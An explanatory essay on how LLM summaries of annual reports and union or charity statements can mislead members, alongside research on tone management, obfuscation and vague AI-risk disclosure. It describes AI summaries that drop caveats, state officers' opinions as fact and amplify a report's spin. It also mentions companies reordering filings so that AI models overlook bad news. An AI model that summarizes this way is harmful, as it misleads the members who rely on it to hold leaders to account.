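# Machine summaries of the reports that hold leaders to account

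## Reports to members and how a summary can fail them

The leaders of companies, trade unions, pension schemes, charities and co-operatives run them on other people's behalf and must account for themselves in regular reports, usually once a year. Many of these reports are very long, so some people now read a summary by a large language model (LLM) instead. An LLM is an AI system that has learned from text to read and write language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The summary saves hours, but it can leave out the loss, pay rise or auditor's warning that would have changed the reader's mind about the leaders.

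### Members and their reports

"Member" here means anyone who has a right to a report from an organisation's leaders and some say over them. In UK company law the members are the shareholders. They receive an annual report and accounts covering the year's performance, the board's strategy and its approach to risk. A listed company's report also breaks down each director's pay into salary, bonus, share awards, pension and other benefits. Shareholders cast an advisory vote on that pay report every year and a binding vote on the policy for future pay every three years. The UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 November, proposed to drop the advisory vote because shareholders have already approved the policy behind the pay. They could still question directors at the annual meeting, vote against them, sell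 their shares or, in some circumstances, sue. Listed companies in the United States file a comparable annual report, the 10-K, and shorter quarterly ones, the 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The obvious reason to want a summary is that the reports are long. The average report from a FTSE 100 company, one of the hundred largest on the London market, runs to 152,000 words, according to the UK government's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape*. The head of the Quoted Companies Alliance puts the average at 45,000 on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, in *Smaller listed firms have great concerns over audit*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW.

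Union members get a much shorter document. A UK trade union must send a yearly return to the Certification Officer, the independent official who oversees unions, and within eight weeks must issue a statement to its members. According to the Certification Officer's *Submit an annual return for a trade union*, the statement must include total income and spending, the same totals for any political fund, the pay and benefits of the general secretary, the president and the executive, and the auditor's report. It must also explain that members who suspect a financial irregularity can take it to the union's officials, its trustees, the auditor, the Certification Officer or the police, and should consider legal advice before going to court. Members can also leave the union, and those who joined since March 2018 can stop paying into the political fund. The Certification Officer's *Annual Report 2024-25*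 (2025) has separate chapters on members' complaints and financial irregularities.

Some charities have voting members. In many others the trustees are the only members, and the report's outside readers are donors and the people the charity serves. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Charity reporting and accounting* (2016) describes the yearly package as a trustees' report, a set of accounts and a return to the regulator. A charitable incorporated organisation (a legal form only for charities) must send in its report whatever its income, while a trust or an unincorporated association must do so once its income passes £25,000. The Commission then puts the report on its website, according to its *Prepare a charity trustees’ annual report*, so anyone can read it or paste it into a chatbot.

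Pension trustees prepare an annual report and accounts too, but savers rarely get to vote on them. Savers can complain, help choose the trustees whom members nominate, and in some schemes move their money. Co-operatives are closer to unions, with an elected board and usually one vote per member.

All these rights depend on members having certain information. A shareholder deciding whether to re-elect a director needs to know about losses and about risks to next year's results. Members need to know what leaders are paid because leaders have a personal interest in it. They need the auditor's report because someone outside the leadership wrote it, and an auditor may draw attention to a doubtful item even while approving the accounts. They also need to know about dissent, since a large vote against directors' pay shows other shareholders that they are not alone in their doubts. Finally, they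 need the caveats, which limit or change how another statement should be read, such as a note that profit rose only because the company sold a factory.

Leaders have reasons to play down most of this. The UK government accepts that this is true of pay, and wants to keep specific disclosure rules so that directors do not decide what is relevant about their own earnings. But it proposes to cut other requirements, including the duty to describe how a company is responding to significant dissent over pay.

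### Three versions of the same year

A member may read the full report, a summary by the leaders or a machine summary. The leaders' summary can be a chair's letter at the front of a company report or a union's statement to its members. The leaders have an interest in how it reads, and tone management (choosing words rosier or gloomier than the results justify) is an old practice. But they put their names to it, every member sees the same text, and anyone can challenge them over it later. An LLM has no position in the organisation to protect, but nobody there has approved its summary, and two members who ask for one may get different texts without knowing it.

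A member who asks a chatbot to shorten a company report may be getting a machine's summary of text that another machine helped to write. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company reporting in the UK, commissioned a survey that drew 103 responses between February and April 2026. In the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*, 61% of respondents reported using generative AI to draft narrative sections, and 36% of companies used AI to check tone. Interviewees were more cautious and mostly described using it for routine first drafts.

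It is much less clear how many members do this. Anyone with a ChatGPT account, free or paid, can attach a document and ask for a summary, as OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* explains. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reports a survey by the fund manager Fidelity in which 23% of UK retail investors (private individuals) used AI to help inform investment decisions. The share was 36% among under-35s and 5% among over-55s. But this could mean asking for share tips rather than for a summary of a report. Researchers who analysed more than 1.7 million stock-related queries on a Chinese AI platform found that retail investors rarely asked it to summarise company filings, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. One of the researchers, Wu Fan, suggests that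 some users distrust such summaries and that many prefer ones from established intermediaries. Neither the survey nor the query analysis covers union members or pension savers, so there is not nearly enough evidence to claim that most members now read machine summaries.

### How a language model shortens a report

Software first cuts the report into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns them into numbers. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, computing each from the report, the request and what it has written so far. It selects what to keep as it writes, within any length limit the user has set. It has no separate step for listing every fact in the report and marking those a member would need, unless the user or the product adds one.

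That choice follows a pattern. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise medical trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 200 words down to 10. They tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each version, and ranked highest the information that survived at 10 words. The rankings barely changed from run to run, but they agreed poorly with the ratings of 18 experts. The average correlation was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the trial abstracts, all three doctors rated the statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

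Some of that gap reflects disagreement among the experts, which was wide for the research papers. Even the newest models in the test date from 2024. Trienes and colleagues also asked the models which topics were important, and the answers only loosely matched what the models kept in their summaries (an average correlation of 0.33). If a member asks a chatbot what is important in a report, the answer is therefore a weak guide to what its summary will leave out. Telling the chatbot what to look for, such as pay or the auditor's report, is more promising, and the researchers recommend giving explicit priorities of that kind.

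A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so it may not receive the whole of a long report. *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, an undated OpenAI guide to the chatbot's business version, puts the limit for uploaded text at 110,000 tokens. If a document is longer, the system passes the first 110,000 to the model and sends the rest only to a search index, from which it fetches passages that seem relevant to the user's request. By the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words, an average FTSE 100 report comes to about 200,000 tokens, so a little over half would go in directly. UK company reports generally open with the leaders' account of the year and put the auditor's report and the accounts towards the back, so these later sections are more likely to be left to the search. A request to "summarise this report" gives the search little indication of which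 passages to fetch, and OpenAI warns that the system can struggle to summarise very large documents. These limits change quickly and some models accept far more text, but a successful upload doesn't show that the model has received the whole file.

The alternative is to split the document into chunks, summarise each one and work only from those summaries. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests summaries of whole books, describes two ways of doing this. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises every chunk separately and then merges the results. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after each chunk. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the example size given in *BookAsSumQA*, an average FTSE 100 report would make about a hundred chunks. A headline figure may then appear sixty chunks before the note that qualifies it. If the model leaves the note out of its summary of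 the later chunk, it cannot recover the note when it merges the summaries.

### What can go wrong

An invented example makes the failures easier to see. Suppose that a trade union's annual report contains these six facts:

- (a) Income was £10.4m, up 4% from £10.0m.
- (b) Of that, £0.9m came from selling a building. Without the sale, income fell 5%.
- (c) Membership fell 3%.
- (d) The general secretary's pay rose 9%.
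- (e) The auditor draws attention to a legal claim against the union whose outcome is uncertain.
- (f) The union opened a training centre.

A member asks a chatbot for a short summary and gets this: "Income rose 4% to £10.4m, and the union opened a new training centre." The summary is accurate but leaves out (b) to (e), which might have led the member to vote against the general secretary or to ask at the next conference how large the claim is.

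The summary leaves out (c), (d) and (e), which the reader needed. Leaving out (b) is a different problem, because it changes the meaning of (a), which the summary keeps. A reader who doesn't know about the sale would take (a) as a sign of growth, when the union's ordinary income is shrinking.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often context of this sort disappears. They took 300 extracts from the quarterly filings of very large US companies, from the part where managers explain the results, and asked a model to list the most material facts in a fixed number of bullet points. They then broke the extracts into single facts and sorted these into headline results, context (caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts) and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries, which were about 4% as long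 as the originals. Most of the context survived in summaries of earnings calls, where managers present results and take questions, because the transcripts were shorter and more of the facts fitted. For the same reason, a summary of a union's brief statement to members might keep more context than a summary of a company's 150,000 words, though Lee and colleagues tested only large listed companies.

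Injection, the reverse of omission, means that the summary contains something the source does not. The chatbot would have injected a claim if it had added that this was the union's third year of growth. A subtler form presents an opinion as a fact. If the union's officers write that they expect to defeat the legal claim and the summary reads "the claim will fail", it has dropped both the attribution to the officers and their uncertainty. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, calls this viewpoint distortion.

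A summary can also change a report's tone. The phrase "a strong year for the union" would steer the reader without adding or contradicting any figure. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often framed events more, through what they stressed and what they left out. News stories differ from annual reports, and the study compared how often framing occurs, so it does not show whether the framing would flatter an organisation's leaders.

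Injection is easier to catch than omission, since a suspicious reader can search the report for the doubtful claim. Nothing in the summary shows what was omitted, and counting omissions requires first deciding what the summary should include. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts a name or number as injected if it appears in neither the source nor a reference summary, and as omitted if it appears in the reference summary but not in the machine's. The omission count therefore depends on what the writer of the reference summary chose to include. If the invented union's general secretary had written the reference summary and left out the 9% pay rise, a machine summary that also left it out would not be counted as omitting it.

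## How report writers soften bad news for human and machine readers

Report writers may have softened the bad news before a machine summarizes it. They can do this while including every fact the rules require, through tone management or obfuscation, which makes bad news hard to find or understand. Most research on both practices covers listed companies, whose reports are public and easy to compare with later profits. Union officers and charity trustees face similar temptations, but these studies do not cover them.

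### Dense language

The officers of the invented trade union could write: "Income rose 4%, but only because we sold a building. Without the sale, it would have fallen 5%." Or they could write: "Total income increased by 4%, incorporating a non-recurring contribution from the realisation of a property asset, in the absence of which underlying income would have registered a reduction of 5%." Both versions give the same facts, but many members would stop reading the second before they reached the reduction.

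The Fog index, a formula by Robert Gunning, puts a number on the difference:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has three or more syllables. The score represents the years of formal education a reader of average intelligence would need to follow the text on first reading. The plain version averages eight words a sentence, has no complex words and scores 3.2. The other version is a single 30-word sentence with eight complex words, and scores 22.7. By convention, a text that scores 18 or more is unreadable.

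Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, applied the formula to 55,719 annual reports that US listed companies filed between 1994 and 2004. Li (2008), the version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, has the same main findings. The average report scored 19.4, against 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials, so even a company with nothing to hide was likely to file a report that was very hard to read. Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores. A company's report also tended to get harder to read when its earnings fell.

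Reports from loss-making companies scored only 0.16 higher on Fog than those from profitable ones, equivalent to about four more complex words per thousand. They were also about 20% longer, after Li allowed for company size, volatility and other influences. Li calls both effects small, but 20% is a fair amount of extra reading when the median report already had 23,000 words.

Li's more useful result is that profits tend to be less persistent at companies whose reports are harder to read. Persistence measures how much of this year's profit carries over to the next, with 1 meaning all of it. Among profitable companies, persistence over the following year was 0.05 lower for those with fairly dense reports (a Fog score of 20.2) than for those with fairly readable ones (18.4). That is about the same as the effect of accruals, the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, which accountants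 already treat as a warning sign. A dense report from a profitable company is therefore a mild hint that the good year may not be repeated. Li found no matching pattern for losses.

These findings don't prove that managers meant to hide anything, since a company may simply have more to explain after a bad year. Some of Li's results do suggest a motive. The link between low earnings and dense language was more than three times as strong in the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the results in their own words, as in the report as a whole. But managers would also use that section to tell an honest but complicated story. The link between dense language and short-lived profits was stronger where executives held more unexercised share options, which lose value when the share price falls. But readability had no relation to share returns over the next four years,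 so investors seem to have understood what the dense reports implied. Li admits that the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle".

The extra length came more from the notes to the accounts, which a chatbot may leave to a search, than from the MD&A.

### When the subject is complicated

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, objected to treating all complex language as an attempt to hide information. A company that has restructured its debts may need technical terms to describe them accurately, and a simpler account could leave investors less informed.

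To separate information from obfuscation, the researchers compared managers' language with that of the analysts who question them on earnings calls. Analysts want answers and have little reason to be obscure, so the complexity of their language gives a rough idea of how much the subject requires. The researchers treated the complexity in managers' language that fitted this benchmark as information and the excess as obfuscation.

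They then compared each part with how easily investors could trade the company's shares. Trading tends to dry up when people suspect that others know more than they do. According to Arnold (2018), in a CFA Institute digest of the same title, the researchers used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011. Informative complexity was associated with easier trading and obfuscation with harder trading, by as much as 12% at median values. Earlier work had not separated the two and found only that complex language was associated with worse-informed investors. The language of poorly performing companies contained both obfuscation and useful detail.

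A member with an annual report has no analysts' questions to compare it with. The Fog index can't help either, because it counts the syllables in "amortisation" whether or not the company needed the word. A high score shows that a report is hard to read, but reveals little about why. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges*, a review of the field, argues more broadly that studies of readability struggle to separate difficult language from other kinds of complexity.

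Difficult writing may also backfire on managers. In a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017), Scott Asay, Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp describe how investors relied more on outside information when a disclosure was hard to read than when it was easy. Machine summaries are usually very easy to read. The 2017 work did not test whether the same habit carries over to them, but if it does, a member who would have been suspicious of a murky report may accept a clear summary of it without looking further.

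### Cheerful language

Tone is harder to judge than density, because a company with good results should sound pleased with them. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, dealt with this by asking how positive a company sounded compared with how positive its results would lead one to expect:

Abnormal tone = actual tone − tone predicted from the company's results, risk and complexity

Researchers usually measure actual tone by counting positive words and subtracting negative ones. They predict tone with a statistical model of how it normally varies with a company's circumstances. If a press release has 20 more positive than negative words per thousand, and the model predicts 12 for a company with those results, the abnormal tone is 8 per thousand. An equally positive release about much better results might have no abnormal tone.

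Huang and colleagues measured abnormal tone in US companies' earnings press releases. Companies with higher abnormal tone later had lower earnings and cash flows. Abnormal tone was higher when managers had reason to make a good impression, for instance when results had only just met a target, or around a share issue or a takeover. It was also higher at companies that later had to correct their accounts. It was lower around grants of share options to employees, when a low share price benefits the recipients.

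Investors were misled at first. Share prices rose with abnormal tone on the announcement, then fell back over the next one and two quarters. Companies were more likely to rely on tone if they were older or had little room left to inflate profits through accounting choices. This fits the idea that tone substitutes for manipulating the numbers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that managers use it to mislead.

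In the UK, by contrast, Rahman (2017) found no sign of tone management in either first-quarter or third-quarter trading updates. The working paper, *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, covers 1,032 of these short updates, which non-financial companies in the FTSE All-Share index issued between 2008 and 2013. Rahman read them by hand, marked each statement as positive, neutral or negative, and calculated abnormal tone with the same kind of model. Companies that sounded unusually cheerful in third-quarter updates went on to report higher earnings and cash flows for the year, while first-quarter tone was often just noise.

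Both results can be right, partly because abnormal tone is whatever tone the model fails to explain. That includes spin, but also a manager's honest knowledge of, for example, a large order that has not yet reached the accounts. Timing also matters. Rahman points out that companies announce annual results near the start of the next financial year, when investors know least about how that year will go and would take longest to catch a misleading statement. By the third quarter they know much more, and false optimism would soon damage a manager's credibility. This is a bit worrying for members, because the annual report reaches them when managers have most to gain from sounding too confident.

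Rahman also found that bad news was more reliable than good news. In the third quarter, unusually negative language predicted both lower earnings and lower cash flows, while unusually positive language predicted only higher earnings. A member who has time to check only part of a report would do better to start with the bad news.

### Writing for software

Companies began to adjust their wording for software well before LLMs. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used the SEC's download records to estimate how often programs, rather than people, fetched each company's filings. Companies that expected more machine readers filed documents that were easier for software to process. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which became a standard tool for scoring the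 tone of filings. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the listed words, relative to words that only a general-purpose dictionary classes as negative. This comparison helps rule out better news as the cause, because better news would have reduced both kinds of word.

The programs of that period mostly counted words, so a company could improve its score by swapping one word for another. An LLM takes the surrounding sentence into account, so the same swap should achieve less. To influence an LLM, a company might do better to change where information appears.

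Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies are drafting filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives would rather not highlight. But it names no company and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

Its best evidence that the trick could work comes from a class that Bradford Levy teaches at the University of Chicago. One group of students tries to get a more favourable response from an LLM to a company's filing by moving paragraphs without rewriting them. They might, for example, move section seven of the 10-K, normally management's discussion and analysis, to the front so that the managers' own account comes first. Some models give less weight to whatever ends up near the middle. Another group then tries to undo the bias. Investors likewise have to anticipate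 what companies might do and write prompts that counter it.

The article gives no success rates for either group. The exercise makes it plausible that order alone can change a model's answer, but a class assignment doesn't show what company lawyers do. To establish that, researchers would have to show that filings changed as investors adopted LLMs, with bad news moving to places models tend to overlook. They would also need to test current models, because a newer release may not share an older model's weakness. Moving a section to the front also makes it more likely to fit within a chatbot's upload limit.

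The same tools can make it less effective to bury bad news deep in a report. Wesley Gray, who runs the asset manager Alpha Architect, told Bloomberg that information used to lie deep in corporate documents. "But now everyone has a supercomputer," he said. AlphaSense, which sells AI search tools to investors, says a user can ask whether Tesla has made any material change to its accounting policies in recent years and get an answer with citations. A person with a specific question can therefore find what a company has buried, while someone who asks only for a summary is much more exposed to the company's choice of order and emphasis.

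Consultants now openly advise companies on writing for LLMs, though their stated aim is to get reports noticed. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?*, written for investor relations officers, describes a study of more than 2,500 prompts about 20 listed European companies. Chatbots cited companies with annual reports in web format 3.05 times as often as companies that relied mainly on PDFs. Their answers were accurate 71% of the time for the web-format companies and 54% for the others. The author, Eloy Barrantes, has an interest in the result because he is chief executive of nexxar, a company in the reporting business that helped to run the study. Companies that pay for a web report may also differ in other ways, such as how much press coverage they get.

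Barrantes argues that members would gain if chatbots relied on audited reports rather than on Reddit. But he also notes that modern reports may carry descriptive summaries and structured metadata, which are labels in the page's code that identify its contents for software. The company writes those summaries, so a member whose chatbot relies on them could get the leaders' own version of the year and believe it is independent.

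### Risk sections that AI helped to write

AI drafting may leave fewer facts in a report, whereas obfuscation and tone management leave the facts there for a determined reader to find. *When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' 10-K filings between 2019 and 2024. The sentences came from the risk-factor section, which lists what could go wrong. The researchers, an associate professor at Esade and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan, found a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

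Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, so they would do well on the Fog index. They were also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Smoothing the prose can easily turn "our main supplier's contract ends in June and we have not found a replacement" into "we depend on third-party suppliers".

Investors appeared to learn less from these filings. In the minutes after release, trading volumes were lower, price reactions were weaker and prices took longer to reflect the news. The researchers suggest that formulaic language may make new information harder to spot, especially on days when dozens of companies file at once. Alternatively, investors may have come to expect little from such sections and stopped reading them closely. Small investors traded more after filings with heavy AI use, and the researchers worry that these investors are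 more likely than professionals to take a polished document at face value.

The researchers' method must have labelled some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed, because a 38% rise requires a starting figure above zero. Some of these were probably human-written boilerplate that resembles AI text, and the later count may include plenty of it too. Companies with little new to report may also be the most willing to leave the drafting to AI, in which case the software would not have made their risk sections vague. Even so, the pattern matters for members in the UK, where most respondents to the FRC's survey used generative AI to draft narrative sections. A chatbot asked for the main risks in a vague report has less to work with, however good it is at summarising.

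### Facts that never reach the report

Faithfulness and coverage compare a summary with its source, so neither can detect what leaders left out of the report or described too vaguely to be useful. Measuring how often this happens is difficult because it requires either a test of what counts as specific or an outside record of what the company could have disclosed. Of two October 2026 studies on risks from AI, one supplies such a test and the other such a record. The subject is narrow, but companies have started to write a great deal about it in a short time.

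In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an LLM to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. In 2020, 2.8% of reports mentioned AI as a risk. By 2025 the share was 41.2% of 1,561 reports, but only 4.3% counted as substantive. A substantive passage had to describe how the risk arises and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In one example, a company was spending £5m to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a set date. The least substantive passages were boilerplate such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", which could appear in almost any report.

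Of the reports that mentioned AI risk, 78.5% got the middle rating, for statements like "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations". That names an area of risk, but a shareholder could not tell from it how many of the company's AI systems pose a risk or what the board has done about them.

Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one very specific paragraph and three vague ones would not count as substantive. The share of reports with at least one specific passage is presumably higher than 4.3%. The line between the middle and top ratings is also a matter of judgement, and only one person labelled the 474 passages that the researchers used to check the classifier. These problems affect the exact figure more than the general picture, since the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is very wide. Smaller companies told their members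 even less, with only 6.4% of reports from AIM mentioning AI risk, compared with 68.6% of those from the FTSE 100.

US filings show a similar rise. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of those disclosures were generic or said little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

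Boards can have honest reasons for being vague. Many are new to AI and may have nothing more precise to report. Others may fear that a specific statement will be quoted in a lawsuit, or may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they have thought about it. Jaworski and Sutton cannot tell from the text alone which reason applies. Neither can a member reading a summary, and a fluent summary may make "we monitor AI risks closely" sound more definite than it is.

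A company can fairly say that it doesn't know whether a risk will lead to harm, but it is harder to say that about something that has already happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that draws on media reports. They matched 307 incidents since 2019 to 21 US listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the SEC for the following 12 months.

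| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the others it matched just one. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice might have written about chatbots without mentioning safety. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 incidents that had seemed undisclosed, and found nothing they had missed.

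The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, the US property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to Cruise, its self-driving car business. How badly people were hurt seems to have mattered less. Companies substantively disclosed two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated as severe, but there were so few disclosures overall that the study could easily have missed a real link with severity.

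The companies did not necessarily break the rules. US law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no US rule specifically required them to report AI incidents in this period. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, and a harm that was serious for the people involved may be too small to affect the profits of a company that size. Chincholikar and Chawla searched only those three types of filing, so a company may have discussed an incident on an earnings call or its own website. But a shareholder who cares about how the directors manage AI, and not only about what it costs, could upload all those filings to a chatbot and still not learn of most of the incidents. The incident database and the press reports behind it would be better sources.

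## Whether a machine summary removes management's tone or repeats it

No summary can restore facts that leaders kept out of a report, but a machine summary might remove the favourable tone from the facts they included. The program has no bonus or re-election at stake, so it has no reason to emphasise the union's new training centre over the legal claim against it. Brian White, who teaches accounting at the University of Texas, makes this argument in Texas McCombs' *To Remove Corporate Bias, Let Algorithms Summarize Earnings*, saying that managers can cherry-pick good news when they write a summary, while algorithms are "relatively neutral".

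There is good evidence that managers' summaries tend to be more positive than the text they summarise. A draft paper, *Automatic Summarization of Corporate Disclosures* (Cardinaels, Hollander and White, 2017), examined the fourth-quarter earnings releases, which announce a company's results, of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies. Of the 96 usable releases, 78 included a summary by the managers. Positive words made up 5.5% of these summaries and 2.3% of the text they summarised. Negative words made up 0.7% of the summaries and 1.2% of the text. The evidence about summaries written by algorithms is more mixed, and it comes from programs that predate LLMs.

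### Programs that copy sentences

*Automatic summarization of earnings releases* (Cardinaels, Hollander and White, 2019) relies mainly on a program called LexRank, which compares every pair of sentences in a document by the words they share. A sentence ranks highly if it resembles many others, especially others that rank highly. The program then copies the top-ranked sentences into the summary unchanged, so it can't add positive wording of its own.

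To measure bias, the researchers had 98 people read a full earnings release from either Boeing or the retailer Target. Each person then rated five summaries of it, one by the managers and four by different algorithms, without knowing where any of them came from. The scale ran from −50, if the summary made the company look worse than the full release did, to +50, if it made the company look better. The draft gives these average scores:

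| Source of the summary | Boeing | Target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8.4 | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| LexRank | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| SumBasic | 13.8 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| KLSum | 15.3 | −0.5 | 6.1 |
| Latent Semantic Analysis | 1.3 | 14.3 | 8.8 |

LexRank did best overall, mostly because of its results on Target's release. Target's managers had said little about a credit-card breach and the company's struggling Canadian business. Of the 57 people who read that release, 20 said the managers' summary lacked important information about these events, and 11 said the same of LexRank's.

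But each of the other three algorithms produced a more positive summary than the managers did for one of the two companies. Those differences were not statistically significant, so they may be noise, but a program with no stake in the company can still pick flattering sentences by accident.

The researchers chose LexRank for their main experiment because it had done best. They disguised another Target release, for the first quarter of 2016, as one from an invented retailer. Ninety people with some investing experience rated the value of the company's shares from 0 to 100, looked at the release and rated the shares again. One group first read the managers' summary, another read LexRank's, and a third had no summary. Everyone could open the full release. The average rating rose by 7.7 points with the managers' summary and by 0.4 with LexRank's, and fell by 0.1 with no summary.

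Each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between the two summaries is significant only on a one-sided test. That test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, but the result is still not very strong evidence.

LexRank's summary included the 5.4% fall in Target's sales that quarter, which the managers' summary left out. Yet readers of the two summaries were about equally likely to name sales or revenue as a factor in their rating (34% with LexRank's and 36% with the managers'), so the managers' summary may have changed how people interpreted the release more than what they found in it. The share was 46% among people with no summary, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Some answers were also too vague to show whether the person meant the fall.

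LexRank kept the sentence about the fall in sales because it shared words with the rest of the release, not because the news was important. Target had sold its pharmacy business, so the release often used words such as "sales", "sale" and "pharmacy", and the sentence contained all of them. When the researchers deleted some of these words elsewhere in the release, LexRank dropped the sentence. A company that understood this could have hidden a bad result from LexRank by wording it differently from the rest of the release.

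The bias scale compares a summary with the release, so a summary that faithfully repeats a rosy release scores zero. This limitation matters more for members. The disguised release contained 21 positive words and 5 negative ones. People who read LexRank's summary valued the company about as highly as people who had only the release, so LexRank avoided the positive slant that managers added in their summary but not any slant already in the release. Cardinaels and colleagues note that if managers write a release cautiously to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, an automatic summary may repeat that caution too.

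Most members are more likely to want a summary of an annual report than of an earnings release, and the early algorithms did worse on annual reports. In a separate test with 303 people, Cardinaels and colleagues found that participants rated automatic summaries of earnings releases as more credible than the managers' own, at 70.6 out of 100 against 65.2. For the MD&A section of the annual report, participants rated the managers' summaries as more credible, at 72.1 against 68.8, and more useful. The researchers suspect that the algorithms mistook boilerplate for important content.

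White also told Texas McCombs that people felt more confident in their judgements with an automatic summary than with none. In the 2017 draft, confidence averaged 73 out of 100 with the automatic summary and 70 with none, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers of the managers' summary averaged 63.

### A model that writes its own sentences

An LLM composes new sentences, so it could drop the managers' adjectives or add to them. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) examined what GPT-3.5 Turbo did, a model from the family behind the first ChatGPT. The study is now mainly of historical interest. A revised draft from January 2024 carries a notice that the findings are "preliminary and subject to revision" and that the researchers are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

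The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 1,790 MD&A sections and 8,537 earnings call transcripts from a random sample of non-financial US companies, covering 2009 to 2020. They instructed it to use only the information in the text and set no limit on length. GPT-3.5 could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, including its answer, so they had it summarise long documents in chunks and joined the results. The average MD&A shrank from 17,901 words to 3,779, and the average call transcript to about 30% of its original length.

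To measure tone, they counted positive and negative words from the lists by Loughran and McDonald:

Tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

An MD&A with 40 positive and 60 negative words would score −0.2. If its summary kept 8 of the positive words and 16 of the negative ones, the summary would score −0.33, making it more negative in tone than the original.

Kim and colleagues found that the summaries exaggerated the tone of their sources. They split the documents into a more positive half and a more negative half, and the two halves differed more in tone in GPT-3.5's summaries than in the originals. For earnings calls, average tone rose from 0.398 to 0.424 in the positive half and fell from 0.092 to 0.082 in the negative half. These shifts are small. The spread of scores widened much more, especially for MD&As, but some of that could be because a short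 text has fewer tone words and therefore a more erratic score.

The researchers say the summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals, and those of negative documents more negative. But they divided the documents at the median tone, not at zero. The average MD&A scored −0.36, so most of those in the "positive" half probably still had more negative words than positive ones, and their summaries were less negative. The average call in the "negative" half was slightly positive. GPT-3.5 seems to have exaggerated how far a document's tone differed from that of others of its kind, so a report only a little less negative than usual could get a noticeably more positive summary.

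The summaries did make the gloomier half of the MD&As easier to read. Their average score on a version of the Fog index adjusted for financial terms fell from 10.4 to 10.0. The score for the more positive half rose from 9.7 to 10.3, so the gloomier reports were no longer the harder ones to read. On average, GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals, sentence for sentence, but they saved readers time because they were shorter.

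### News or spin

Whether amplification helps members depends on what the model amplified. Kim and colleagues suggest that executives hedge their views with precautionary statements that contain little information, and that removing these makes the real message clearer. That is plausible for a sentence such as "actual results may differ materially from our expectations". Boilerplate fell from 5.5% of the words in an MD&A to 2.7% of the words in its summary.

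But a report's abnormal tone may be high because the managers were spinning poor results. A summary that sharpens that tone would then strengthen the spin, and dropping the hedges would make it worse, since some hedges are caveats that members need. Counting positive and negative words cannot distinguish this case from the one Kim and colleagues have in mind, because a positive word scores the same whether or not the results justified it.

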